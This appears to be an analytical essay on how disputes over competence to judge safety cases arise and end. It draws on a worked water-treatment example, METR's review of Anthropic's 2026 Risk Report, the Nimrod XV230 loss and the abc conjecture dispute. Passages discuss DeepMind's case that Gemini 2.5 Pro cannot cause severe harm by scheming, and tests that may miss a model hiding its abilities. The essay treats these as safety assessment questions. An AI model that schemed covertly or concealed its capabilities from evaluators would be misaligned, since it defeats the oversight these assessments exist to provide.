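# Resolving disputes over who is competent to judge a safety case

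## Safety cases and the three disputes they give rise to

A safety case is an argument, laid out in steps and backed by evidence, for why a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that the British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965. Other industries followed, including aerospace, healthcare and carmaking. The older approach was to show that a plant or vehicle obeyed fixed design rules. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened faith in those rules, because a company could follow all of them without asking whether its system was safe. A safety case lets the company choose its methods but requires it to explain why the result is acceptable, and the system is considered unsafe until the explanation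 is convincing. Most practitioners think this works, though there is little empirical evidence either way.

Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have recently begun to write safety cases too. Writing and checking a safety case both require specialists. When specialists disagree about whether a safety case succeeds, most people with a stake in the answer can't follow the argument, so they end up asking which specialists to believe.

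The developer is the organisation that builds the system, and it usually writes the safety case. An assessor is a person or body that judges whether the case succeeds. The relying party is whoever has to act on that judgement without being able to check the argument, such as a board of directors, a regulator or the public. One body can hold two of these roles, as when a regulator both reviews a case and decides on it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, expect assessors to understand the underlying reasons why the system is safe and to examine a few parts in depth, but not to redo the developer's work or look at every detail.

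The relying party could once take a good safety case as a sign in itself that the people who wrote it understood the system. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) warns that this inference is getting weaker. Release schedules leave less time for scrutiny, and AI tools can produce documents that look coherent but that no human fully understands.

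### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a water company wants an AI model to set the chlorine dose at one treatment plant. Its safety case might consist of five claims:

- Letting the model set the dose at this plant is safe enough for the next twelve months, where "safe enough" means less than one chance in 10,000 that badly dosed water reaches a household.
- The model's doses can harm people only by putting too much chlorine in the water or too little.
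- Water with too much chlorine does not leave the plant, because a valve shuts automatically.
- Water with too little chlorine does not leave the plant, because a technician tests every tank before release.
- The sensor that triggers the valve detects overdoses.

The statement about the twelve months is the top claim, and the other four are sub-claims. The claim about the sensor is one level below the other sub-claims because it supports the claim about the valve. An argument step is the inference from sub-claims to the claim above them. The bottom level is evidence, such as a record of 500 trial overdoses, all of which the sensor caught.

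A defeater is a specific doubt that would undermine a step if left unanswered. "The model can change the sensor's alarm setting" is a serious defeater because it breaks the link between a working sensor and a closed valve. The company can answer it, for instance by showing that the sensor runs on separate hardware, and that answer becomes a further claim with its own evidence. When a defeater has no full answer, Bloomfield and Rushby want the developer to record it as a residual doubt and estimate how likely and how serious it is.

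### What an assessor may be asked

"Is this safety case any good?" can mean at least three things, and an assessor can give different answers to them.

One dispute is over whether the steps follow, that is, whether the top claim would have to be true if all the sub-claims were. Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, holds that a developer should aim for steps this strict. (An assurance case is a safety case generalised to any property, such as security.) If the sub-claims merely suggest the claim, the reasoning has a gap, and nobody can estimate its size without knowing what is missing. It is better to find the missing assumption and write it down. In the chlorine example, the missing assumption is that the model cannot touch the sensor.

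Another dispute is over whether the evidence supports the claims that rest on it. The sensor caught all 500 overdoses in its trial, but a sensor that misses 0.6 percent of overdoses would do the same about one time in twenty. At that miss rate, the company stays under its limit of one in 10,000 only if the model overdoses the water less than about once in 60 years, and there is so far no evidence of how often it does.

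Another dispute is about whether the conclusion is true. If the plant's pump is too small to deliver a harmful dose, the company is right about overdoses, however poor its sensor trials were.

An assessor can be nearly certain of a conclusion and still think the evidence for it is weak, so the last two questions can have very different answers. Rushby shows this with a worked example, using numbers he admits he made up. Evidence has weight when it is much more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. In the example, correct software passes its tests with probability 98.53 percent and faulty software with probability 33.07 percent. One standard measure of weight divides the difference between these figures by their sum, which gives just under 0.5 out of a maximum of 1. That is poor, since a third of faulty software passes. Yet software that passes has a 99.49 percent probability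 of being correct. Nearly all of that confidence comes from Rushby's starting assumptions, which already imply about 98.5 percent before any testing. When he adds a check on the quality of the specification, the pass rate for faulty software drops to 13.33 percent and the measure rises to 0.76, but the probability that the software is correct rises only to 99.85 percent.

### A right conclusion with too little behind it

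This happened in 2026 to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Its February *Risk Report* (2026) has the form of a safety case, and one section covers the danger that AI automates research and development so fast that it upsets the balance of power or escapes human control. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was not close to fully automating research in key fields, that AI research could serve as an early proxy for the other fields, and that the risk of catastrophe by this route was therefore very low.

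The evidence for the first of those claims was weaker than Anthropic would have liked. Most of the tests had become too easy for Opus 4.6. It scored 0.613 on one internal suite of research tasks, where a score below 0.6 would have let Anthropic rule out that it matched an entry-level researcher. So the argument relied on a survey of 16 technical staff, who said whether the model could replace such a researcher after three months of improvements to the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it met the threshold.

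METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) in May. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. It could reach both conclusions because it graded the major claims separately for the information given, the rigour of the analysis and whether METR itself agreed.

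Some objections to the survey are much more serious than others. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a respondent who put the chance at 45 percent and one who put it at zero would have ticked the same box. METR counted this as a significant issue, and it is hard to see how anyone could conclude "very low" from such answers. METR graded the small sample and the framing as minor issues. The questionnaire opened by telling staff that it was a main input for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

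Five of the 16 initially gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had misread the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges. It found no sign of strong pressure but worried about the method, since staff may feel pushed towards the reassuring answer in conversation. One of the five never answered the question directly, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a negative. METR listed that as a significant issue in its original review.

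METR also questioned some of the steps in the argument. It accepted that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research, and it accepted the conclusion, but it marked itself "uncertain" on whether the first supported the second. An AI that could not fully automate research could still speed up progress enormously by doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results while humans chose the direction. METR thought the early-proxy claim was probably correct but wanted an argument for it.

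METR still agreed with the conclusion, mainly because of evidence outside the report. It had its own measurements of the length of software tasks the Claude models can complete, and Opus 4.6 had by then been on public release for months without any credible report that it was automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic also supplied unpublished material, including examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found helpful but not enough. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the original report.

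Much of this outside evidence arrived after the release, so it bears much more on whether Anthropic was right in February than on whether it had good enough grounds at the time. The absence of reports is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a laboratory that was automating its own research might not announce it. A relying party should also know that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, although it did not, and it removed nothing. The verdict covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Anthropic's more capable Claude Mythos Preview.

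### Disputes about the case, its judges and its standards

A first-order dispute is about whether the safety case itself succeeds. Google DeepMind published a case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, that is, by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One premise was that a scheming model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans, since people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, disputes this premise with two counter-examples in which nobody involved had been stealthy. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 a bad software release at the trading firm Knight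 Capital lost more than $460 million within 45 minutes.

The CrowdStrike example is strong. The Knight Capital example is weaker, because the loss was below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers had set for severe financial harm. A defender of the case could also reply that DeepMind's controls are tighter than CrowdStrike's were. These arguments are about oversight and harm, and none of them concerns who is competent to judge the case.

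A competence dispute is about that fitness. METR had one with Anthropic over the survey respondents. METR doubted that people give calibrated answers about what AI does for their work (a calibrated forecaster's "30 percent" comes true about 30 percent of the time). It based this doubt on its own earlier randomised trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity. The staff were judging only one claim in the safety case, but the dispute has the same form as one over who can judge a whole case. It also calls for a different remedy from a dispute over sample size. Anthropic can fix a small sample by asking more people, but if the respondents can't judge the matter, asking more of them may only make a wrong answer look more certain. Roughly, competence is the ability to tell sound safety cases from unsound ones more reliably than either chance or the relying party.

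Standards disputes concern what counts as good evidence or good argument. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering and law, object that AI safety cases rely mostly on tests run shortly before release. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that test flights are only part of the argument. By this standard, a model could pass every test and still have no adequate safety case. An AI researcher might answer that a trained network doesn't have a design in the way an engine has. Bloomfield and Rushby, who are also safety engineers, broadly speaking, partly agree. They say that finding reasons after the fact may be infeasible for machine learning because these systems lack the structure that would supply them. But that could equally mean that nobody can yet write a good safety case for such a system. Feakins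 and colleagues reply that developers do make choices that matter, such as how to train a model to limit its knowledge of weapons, and that these choices belong in the argument.

Two people could agree on every test result, and consider each other fully competent, and still disagree about basic principles. In 2015 Rushby thought that such disagreements belonged to religion and ethics, and that disagreements about assurance cases concerned reasoning, evidence and interpretation. That may have been fair for aircraft software, where engineers share decades of practice, but it is less obviously true of AI.

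In practice, these kinds of dispute are hard to separate. METR's complaint about the 50 percent box looks like a first-order objection to a piece of evidence, but it would have become a standards dispute if Anthropic had replied that "below 50 percent" is enough to rule out a capability.

### What it means to resolve one

People who ask whether such a dispute can be resolved may mean different things by "resolved". In the most demanding sense, both sides come to agree because one has given the other good reasons. The dispute over the missing survey answer seems to have ended this way. METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence, and dropped the objection from an updated version of its review.

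But a dispute can also end for a third party while the two sides still disagree. A director who knows nothing about AI research can see that "below 50 percent" is compatible with 40 percent, and so has good reason to side with METR on that point whether or not Anthropic concedes it. *Resolution of Deep Disagreement* (Henderson, 2020) likewise treats resolution as something other than simple consensus. "Resolution" here covers both endings, since in both the dispute ends because reasons favour one side.

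A settlement ends a dispute through an accepted procedure or authority, whether or not anyone was persuaded. For example, a regulator refuses the water company its permit, or a board votes to release a model. The parties can also settle by bargaining. In *Splitting a Difference of Opinion*, van Laar and Krabbe (2016) discuss people who cannot resolve a disagreement about a proposed action and negotiate a compromise instead, and they ask when it is legitimate to stop seeking a resolution. The water company and its critics might agree on a six-month trial with twice as many tank tests. That could be sensible, but they would still disagree as much as before about whether the sensor trials proved anything.

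## What competence to judge consists in

The water company and its critics disagree about what 500 trial overdoses prove, and one side will probably eventually say that the other isn't competent to judge. A board or regulator can't assess that charge without some idea of what competence is. Philosophers have written mostly about a related question, what makes someone an expert, and their answers only partly apply to someone assessing a safety case.

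### What makes someone an expert

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) says that an expert in a subject has more true beliefs about it than most people, or fewer false ones, and has enough true beliefs to meet some minimum, which Goldman admits is vague. Goldman adds that an expert can use this knowledge to answer new questions correctly. For safety cases, this ability probably matters more than existing knowledge, because a new system raises questions that nobody has answered yet.

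Goldman distinguishes all this from reputation. A reputational expert is someone whom most people take for an expert, rightly or wrongly. The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* that in practice reputation mostly determines who counts as an expert, since specialists vouch for one another and deny outsiders the right to check. His examples are string theorists, who for years promised tests of their theory that never came, and a school of macroeconomists who promoted each other's work while their models bore little resemblance to reality. Fair or not, these examples make sense only if a person can have the reputation without the ability, which is Goldman's point.

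The philosopher David Coady would drop two of Goldman's conditions, the limit on false beliefs and the minimum level of knowledge. Croce's *On What It Takes to Be an Expert* sets out both objections with examples. A herbalist who suspends judgement on everything in conventional medicine has no false beliefs about an experimental cancer drug, while the oncologists testing it may well have some, yet nobody would ask the herbalist about the drug. People who investigate a subject risk errors that people who ignore it avoid, so having few false beliefs can't be what makes someone an expert. To illustrate the second objection, Croce imagines Emma, who belongs to a closed community run by a faith healer and has read an introductory medical textbook. She knows more medicine than anyone around her and could help them, so on Coady's view she is their medical expert.

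The herbalist example is convincing, but the Emma example is less so, at least for safety cases. As *What Do Experts Know?* points out, anyone who took a chemistry course at college knows more chemistry than most people, but few of them are chemists. A board that knew nothing about AI could easily find someone like Emma, and her advice might be better than the board's own guess but still not nearly good enough to justify releasing a model. Croce thinks that experts are people who can advance their discipline, whether or not they can help laypeople. That is too much to ask of an assessor, who has to find the fault in an argument but doesn't have to advance the field.

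Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, defines expertise by evidence and skill rather than true beliefs. Experts have enough of the relevant evidence to answer their field's questions responsibly, and enough skill to interpret it. Isaac Newton was therefore an expert on the physics of his day, although many of his views were wrong. Ballantyne allows that even a flawless expert will miss the truth where a field's evidence is misleading or its tools are unreliable, which is a problem for a young subject. If nobody's tests can show whether a model is hiding its abilities, even the best-informed person may judge those tests no better than chance.

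An assessor also need not be able to build the system. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in the specialists' language. People acquire this fluency through long immersion in the specialists' talk, and can do so without practising. Collins, a sociologist, spent years among gravitational-wave physicists. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO project, over whether work on a 40-metre prototype had taught the project enough about noise to build detectors four kilometres long. Collins was not a physicist and took his arguments from a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he could follow Barish's answers and press him on them.

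Collins and Evans hold that such understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. They ran imitation games to test whether blind people can talk about the visible world as sighted people do, and found no limit, though they had expected one. They still call the strongest version of their claim a conjecture, because it is hard to show that someone who passes has learned only from talk. A further worry for safety cases is that someone who can pass as a physicist in conversation may still be unable to catch a physicist's mistake. Peer review is probably the best evidence that people who can pass can also catch mistakes. It is the nearest thing in science to assessing a safety case, and Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) say in *Expertise revisited II* that peer reviewers are mainly interactional experts.

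### Telling sound cases from unsound ones

Competence to judge a safety case is the ability to tell sound cases from unsound ones better than chance and better than the relying party could. A case is sound if its steps follow and its evidence supports the claims that rest on it. Someone who is good at predicting which systems will cause accidents may lack this ability, because a safe system can have a poor safety case.

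An assessor's competence consists in how often they approve sound cases and how often they approve unsound ones. If the two rates are equal, their verdict gives no information about whether a case is sound. Suppose 900 out of 1,000 safety cases are sound. An assessor who approves everything without reading it is right 90 percent of the time. A strict assessor who approves 80 percent of the sound cases and 5 percent of the unsound ones is right only 81.5 percent of the time, but approves 5 unsound cases instead of 100.

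The strict assessor also blocks 180 sound cases, which a developer might find intolerable. So judging which of two assessors is better often requires first deciding how bad each kind of error is, and people can disagree about that even when they agree on every fact about the assessors.

This definition draws on both sides of the argument over Goldman's minimum. The comparison with the relying party is in the spirit of Coady's view, since an assessor is of no use to a board that could judge the case equally well alone. "Better than chance" is a very low minimum, and how much better an assessor needs to be depends on the consequences of accepting an unsound case.

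The two numbers also depend on the kind of case. An engineer might catch nearly every bad sensor trial but do no better than chance at judging an argument that a model isn't scheming, because the evidence and the typical mistakes are different. Ballantyne adds that expertise holds only at a particular time. That may matter more than usual in AI, where a test can become too easy within a year, making knowledge of how to read its scores much less useful.

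### Credentials, independence, access and authority

A credential is evidence of competence, but it is only as reliable as the people who award it. Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement among experts, because certifiers pass trainees who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that the certifiers consider basic. If the certifiers are wrong about what is basic, they certify trainees who share their mistake.

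Independence is harder to distinguish from competence, because a lack of it can distort a competent person's verdict. The engineer who designed the dosing model, for example, might know it better than anyone but own shares in the water company. The shares don't remove the knowledge, but they may change what the designer says and perhaps, over time, what the designer notices. If the designer approves 99 percent of sound cases and, because of the shares, 60 percent of unsound ones, an approval is only weak evidence that a case is sound. But a rejection is 40 times as likely if the case is unsound as if it is sound, so the regulator should take it very seriously. Excluding the designer altogether would lose this evidence, and a replacement with no shares but no relevant knowledge would be independent but unable to assess the case.

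Access to evidence changes what an assessor can conclude but doesn't make the assessor more competent. METR's staff could say more after they saw Anthropic's unpublished material, though they were no more able than before.

Authority to decide has a different basis from competence. Collins and colleagues divide public decisions about technology into a technical phase, where people need relevant expertise or experience to have a say, and a political phase, where having a stake entitles them to one. They give the political phase priority in a democracy. Officials may go against expert advice, provided they don't misrepresent what it was or how many experts agreed. By the same reasoning, Collins could have been right about LIGO's noise without gaining the authority to delay the project. A regulator can have full authority to refuse the water company its permit without being able to follow the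 argument about the sensor.

### Judging outside one's own field

A safety case for an AI system usually draws on several fields, so most assessors will be outsiders to some part of it. Ballantyne calls it "epistemic trespassing" when experts pass judgement in fields where they lack competence. Linus Pauling, for example, won Nobel prizes for chemistry and peace, then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment, which later studies did not support.

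The argument also applies to less extreme cases. Some questions, which Ballantyne calls hybridized, need evidence or skills from two or more fields. An expert in only one of those fields who notices this knows that they lack something relevant, and forming a view without it is not a reliable way to reach the truth. The expert therefore has a reason to be less confident, unless there is good reason to think the gap does not matter.

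Ballantyne considers three such defences and thinks that they rarely work. An expert might say that the other field has nothing relevant to add, but knowing that usually requires knowledge of the field. Or the expert might claim to have conclusive evidence already, but then it is odd that people are still arguing. The most tempting defence is that one's skills carry over, and sometimes they do. In an experiment first run in 1908 and repeated in 1941, boys shot at an underwater target, and those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. But skills often don't carry over between fields, and Ballantyne argues that people frequently fail to notice. Even when a skill does carry over, the expert still lacks the other field's evidence.

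A safety engineer who knows no machine learning can still be good at finding holes in an AI safety case's arguments. The CrowdStrike objection to Google DeepMind's safety case, for example, required knowledge of how companies fail, not of how neural networks learn. But the engineer couldn't tell whether a model scored poorly on a set of research tasks because it had reached its limit or because the testers had set it up badly. A machine-learning researcher who has never assessed a safety case could tell a good test from a bad one, but might never think to ask whether the model can change the sensor's alarm setting. Both are competent to judge some of the claims but may be unaware of where their competence ends.

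Ballantyne mentions one honest way round this, which is to judge conditionally that if the other field shows X, then Y follows. Safety cases suit conditional judgements because their sub-claims already divide the work. The engineer can vouch for "if the sensor detects overdoses and the model can't interfere with it, the valve will keep them in the plant" and leave the sensor and the model to other people.

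Some claims still don't belong clearly to one specialist's field. The water company's case says that the model's doses can harm people only by adding too much chlorine or too little. A control engineer would probably accept that, but a water chemist would know that chlorine can react with organic matter in the water to form by-products, even at doses that set off no alarm. Regulators limit some of these by-products as a possible cancer risk. If the company had sent each specialist only the claims in their own field, the chemist might never have seen this one.

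Even when no single person is competent on the whole case, somebody has to know enough about each part to see which specialists it needs. Interactional expertise seems suited to this, since Collins says in Physics World that no expert can have every technical skill that a big collaboration requires. But according to a review of Collins and Evans's book in American Scientist, their scheme makes sense when one specialty is plainly the relevant one and fits less well when several are in contention, as seems to be the case with AI safety cases. Choosing the fields is also a technical judgement that experts can get wrong. Collins and colleagues say that after the Chernobyl accident, scientists treated the contamination of Cumbrian sheep pastures as a matter of isotopes, soil and vegetation, and overlooked what the farmers knew about managing sheep.

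A defender of outsiders might reply that nobody can trespass in a field as new as the assessment of frontier AI safety cases, because everyone in it came from somewhere else. Smith asks who gave experts their authority even in old fields, and he points to outsiders who were right. The journalist Zeynep Tufekci argued for masks early in the Covid-19 pandemic, against official guidance that health authorities later changed.

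This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses an objection because the objector has the wrong degree. It is a much weaker answer to Ballantyne's argument, which requires only that the judge lack relevant evidence and skills, whether or not the field has owners. For AI safety cases, the relevant evidence and skills are scattered across machine learning, statistics and safety engineering. If nobody has all of them, everyone, including the people who built the model, has a reason to be less confident. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that outsiders have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they also require a justified outsider to have a refined sense of how and to whom to defer, which must be difficult to acquire in a field with hardly any track records.

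### Assessors in older industries

Engineering standards have long included some of these distinctions. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, has separate requirements for independence and competence. The assessor need only be a different person for the least critical safety functions, but must come from a different organisation for the most critical ones. For competence, the standard lists factors such as experience, knowledge of the technology and knowledge of safety engineering, and it calls for greater rigour when a design is new. That is sensible, though experienced people are hardest to find for new designs. British guidelines that the Institution of Electrical Engineers helped to publish in 1999 treat independent safety assessment as a separate job, and grade people in it as supervised practitioners, practitioners or experts. Both documents base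 competence mainly on a person's training and past work, which are much easier to document than how often that person has approved a bad case.

The loss of the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 shows how little a formal role can guarantee. On 2 September 2006, leaking fuel caught fire on the aircraft over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had written the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2004, a project team at the Ministry of Defence had completed it in 2005, and the technology company QinetiQ had acted as independent adviser. The Independent noted that QinetiQ had once been part of the ministry. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the official inquiry, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

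The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led that inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary concludes that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire hazard and prevented the loss. BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "Open" and 30 percent "Unclassified". The fatal hazard, a hot duct close to where fuel could collect, was in both groups. The company deliberately did not tell its customer how much it had left undone. The project team failed to read the reports carefully, signed off the work, and later rated the hot duct "Tolerable". QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed person to the critical handover meeting, asked no intelligent questions, and signed off without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

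QinetiQ had the title of independent adviser and the standing to object. It may well have employed engineers who could have found the hazard, but nobody put their ability to use. An assessor who signs without reading approves sound and unsound cases alike, however able their colleagues are. A relying party therefore needs to know both that the assessing organisation has a competent person and that this person did the work.

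Almost everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. As in Rushby's software example, their confidence came mostly from a starting assumption, but this one was false and nobody checked it.

In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) complained of a "triumph of generalists over specialists" at the ministry and called for thorough independence in regulation and auditing. He also wanted organisations that hire outside specialists to remain "intelligent customers" who know enough to question what they buy. According to the UK's Military Aviation Authority (2014), the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations. The four it rejected included one for a professional body for safety experts.

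## Why few people can check, and how doubt moves from the argument to its judges

The advisers who signed off the Nimrod could have found the fire hazard by reading the reports they had. Many checks are much harder, and sometimes only a few people in the world could do them. When those people disagree, the argument tends to shift from the safety case to the people judging it.

### Why checkers are scarce

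Few people can check a safety case, partly because the skill is rare. To check a claim about how fast AI is improving, someone needs to know how developers train models, how test scores mislead, and how much a line through a few noisy points can prove. Most people who know all this work for a developer. METR ran into this problem in autumn 2026, when it investigated how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's belief that the two employees it worked with most closely were Anthropic's best-informed researchers on measuring the speed-up. Developers also want to hire the few qualified people who work elsewhere. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague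 without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

Checking also takes time. METR's investigation took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, or roughly half a year of one person's work on one question about one company. The answer was changing as they worked. Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 times when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR arrived at a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models.

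Some evidence is also withheld from outsiders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety-relevant information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Even a reader with all the relevant skills and enough time couldn't check a claim that rests on such material.

Reliance on judgement that nobody can write down is probably the hardest of the four causes to remove. Collins, the sociologist who argued with LIGO's director, studied this kind of judgement in the early 1970s among laboratories trying to copy a new type of gas laser. He found that no laboratory got one working from written instructions alone, and that those that succeeded had all been in contact with people who had already built one. An assessor's sense that a test score is "too low to be right" may be similar. It could be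 correct and based on years of experience, but a board can't easily tell it from a prejudice.

### How small differences grow

Two people who can both check a safety case may still reach very different verdicts without finding anything definite to argue about. *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tried to quantify confidence in a seven-part fragment of a safety case. If the top claim needs all seven parts to hold, and the doubts about them are independent, then the assessor's overall confidence is the product of their confidence in each part. To be 95 percent confident overall, an assessor needs about 99.3 percent confidence in each part. An assessor who is 95 percent confident in each part ends up near 70 percent overall.

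These two assessors differ by about four points on each part and 25 points on the whole. One might approve the system and the other reject it. Yet both would probably say they were "pretty sure" about any single part, and neither could name a part where the other had made a clear mistake.

The calculation also depends on how the doubts are connected. Suppose the assessor who gives 95 percent to each part has the same worry about all of them, for instance that the testers failed to bring out the model's full capabilities. Then the parts are either all right or all wrong, and overall confidence is 95 percent. If instead at most one part could be wrong at a time, overall confidence is 65 percent. Assessors may never write down their judgement about how the doubts overlap, even though it can change overall confidence by 30 percentage points.

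If two assessors can't find the step on which they disagree, they are likely to explain the disagreement by saying that one of them is too trusting or the other too nervous. That may be true, but they are then disputing each other's competence, and neither has shown that the other made a mistake.

### From the objection to the objector

The same shift can happen when the objection is specific. Suppose a critic tells the water company that its trials don't show whether the sensor works when it is dirty. The company replies that the sensor cleans itself. If the critic accepts this, the dispute is over. But suppose the critic already knew about the cleaning mechanism and still objects. The company can re-examine the sensor, or it can reason that anyone who understood the sensor would see that the objection fails, so the critic doesn't understand it. If it reasons this way, the dispute is now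 about the critic's competence, and every further objection counts as evidence against the critic. The critic can reason about the company in the same way.

The company may be sincere in doubting the critic. Suppose everyone agrees that a competent critic objects to 5 percent of sound cases and 90 percent of unsound ones, while an incompetent critic objects to half of all cases, sound or not. They also agree that this critic is 90 percent likely to be competent. The company starts out 99 percent sure that its case is sound. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, the objection should lower the company's confidence in its case only to about 92 percent, but its confidence that the critic is competent should fall from 90 percent to about 51 percent.

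After hearing the same objection, a regulator who started out 50 percent sure of the case should still be about 90 percent sure that the critic is competent, but only 10 percent sure that the case is sound. Neither the company nor the regulator has reasoned badly, and they disagree about the critic because they started with different opinions of the case. So the company's low opinion of the critic gives the regulator hardly any new information, because it follows from the company's high opinion of its own work.

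Critics sometimes misunderstand, and the company is entitled to say so. But the charge is worth much more if it identifies a mistake that other people can check, such as the critic reading the manual for an older sensor.

The time a check takes creates another problem, because the people willing to spend it are not typical. For example, 100 qualified people might look at a difficult argument for a week. Ninety find it unpromising and go back to their own work. The other ten study it for two years, and nine of them end up convinced. The author can truthfully say that 90 percent of those who have studied the argument properly accept it. But people rarely give two years to something they expect to fail, and by the end they have a stake in its success. If eight of the ten would have come to believe even an unsound argument, nine believers are very weak evidence. The 90 who left may have had good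 reasons, but people don't usually publish an account of getting stuck in the first week.

This selection can also work against a safety case. People who choose a career looking for dangers in AI were probably more worried than most to begin with, and a developer could fairly point this out.

### The abc conjecture

Disputes over competence arise even in mathematics, where they should be easiest to avoid because mathematicians broadly agree on what a proof is and anyone can download the evidence. One of the purest on record is over a claimed proof of the abc conjecture.

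The conjecture concerns two positive whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and their sum c. The product of all the different primes that divide a, b or c is called the radical, and it is usually larger than c. But in the sum 3 + 125 = 128, the primes are 2, 3 and 5, so the radical is only 30. The conjecture, which Joseph Oesterlé and David Masser proposed in 1985, implies that such exceptions are rare. More exactly, for any exponent greater than 1, c exceeds the radical raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases.

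In August 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki, a respected mathematician at Kyoto University, posted four papers, totalling more than 500 pages, in which he claimed to prove the abc conjecture. The proof relied on what he called inter-universal Teichmüller theory, which he had developed largely alone and based on many of his earlier papers. Few people could understand it. In a progress report in December 2014, Mochizuki wrote that, apart from a handful of people already involved in verifying the theory, every researcher in the field was a complete novice in it and not qualified to give a definitive judgement. He had therefore ruled out most of his possible critics more than three years before the best-known objection was made.

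That objection came from Peter Scholze, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, and Jakob Stix. In March of that year they spent about a week in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and his colleague Yuichiro Hoshi. They then wrote a ten-page manuscript, *Why abc is still a conjecture* (2018), which traced the problem to the proof of Corollary 3.12 in the third paper. Very roughly, Mochizuki's argument uses many copies of the same mathematical objects and compares sizes measured in one copy with sizes measured in another. Scholze and Stix argued that one can treat the copies as the same object without losing anything important, and that if the units of measurement are then kept consistent throughout, the inequality meant to prove the conjecture is no longer useful. They did not think a small repair could save the strategy.

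Mochizuki replied at length that Scholze and Stix had misunderstood his theory. In his view, it depends on keeping the copies apart, so their simplification had removed the essential part and they had refuted a different theory. He later called people he thought had made this error the "redundant copies school".

His reply could have been right. A week is not long to study a theory that took many years to build, and an objection to a simplified version of an argument fails if the simplification is illegitimate. However, Scholze and Stix had explained why theirs was legitimate, and most number theorists outside Mochizuki's circle did not find his answer convincing. Other evidence didn't depend on anyone's opinion of Scholze. In 2017, Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, had reported that several people had separately told him they were stuck at the same corollary. If they had only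 lacked experience with the theory, they would probably have got stuck in different places.

Some of Mochizuki's supporters had studied the papers for years, but they were few, several were close colleagues, and the selection effect would produce such a group whether or not the proof worked. The journal of Mochizuki's own institute published the papers in 2021, which changed few minds. He was the journal's chief editor but took no part in the decision. Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona later claimed to have repaired the argument with a different construction, but both Scholze and Mochizuki rejected his version.

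By 2025 Mochizuki was advocating another way to settle the dispute, by formalising the proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every logical step. He called such technology perhaps the only way to free mathematical truth from social and political pressures. The work was then at an early stage. If Lean accepted the formalised proof, Scholze and Stix would be wrong about whether the strategy could work, and nobody would need to ask whether they had understood the theory. A failed attempt would prove much less, because Mochizuki's supporters could say that the people formalising the proof had misunderstood the theory too.

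### Proofs that a computer can check

The Kepler conjecture is a case where formalisation worked. Johannes Kepler suggested in 1611 that no arrangement of equal balls fills more than about 74 percent of space, the density of a greengrocer's stack of oranges. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with help from Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof that combined about 300 pages of mathematics with some three gigabytes of computer code and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* assigned twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99 percent certain of the proof but could not certify all the computer calculations, and the editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy.

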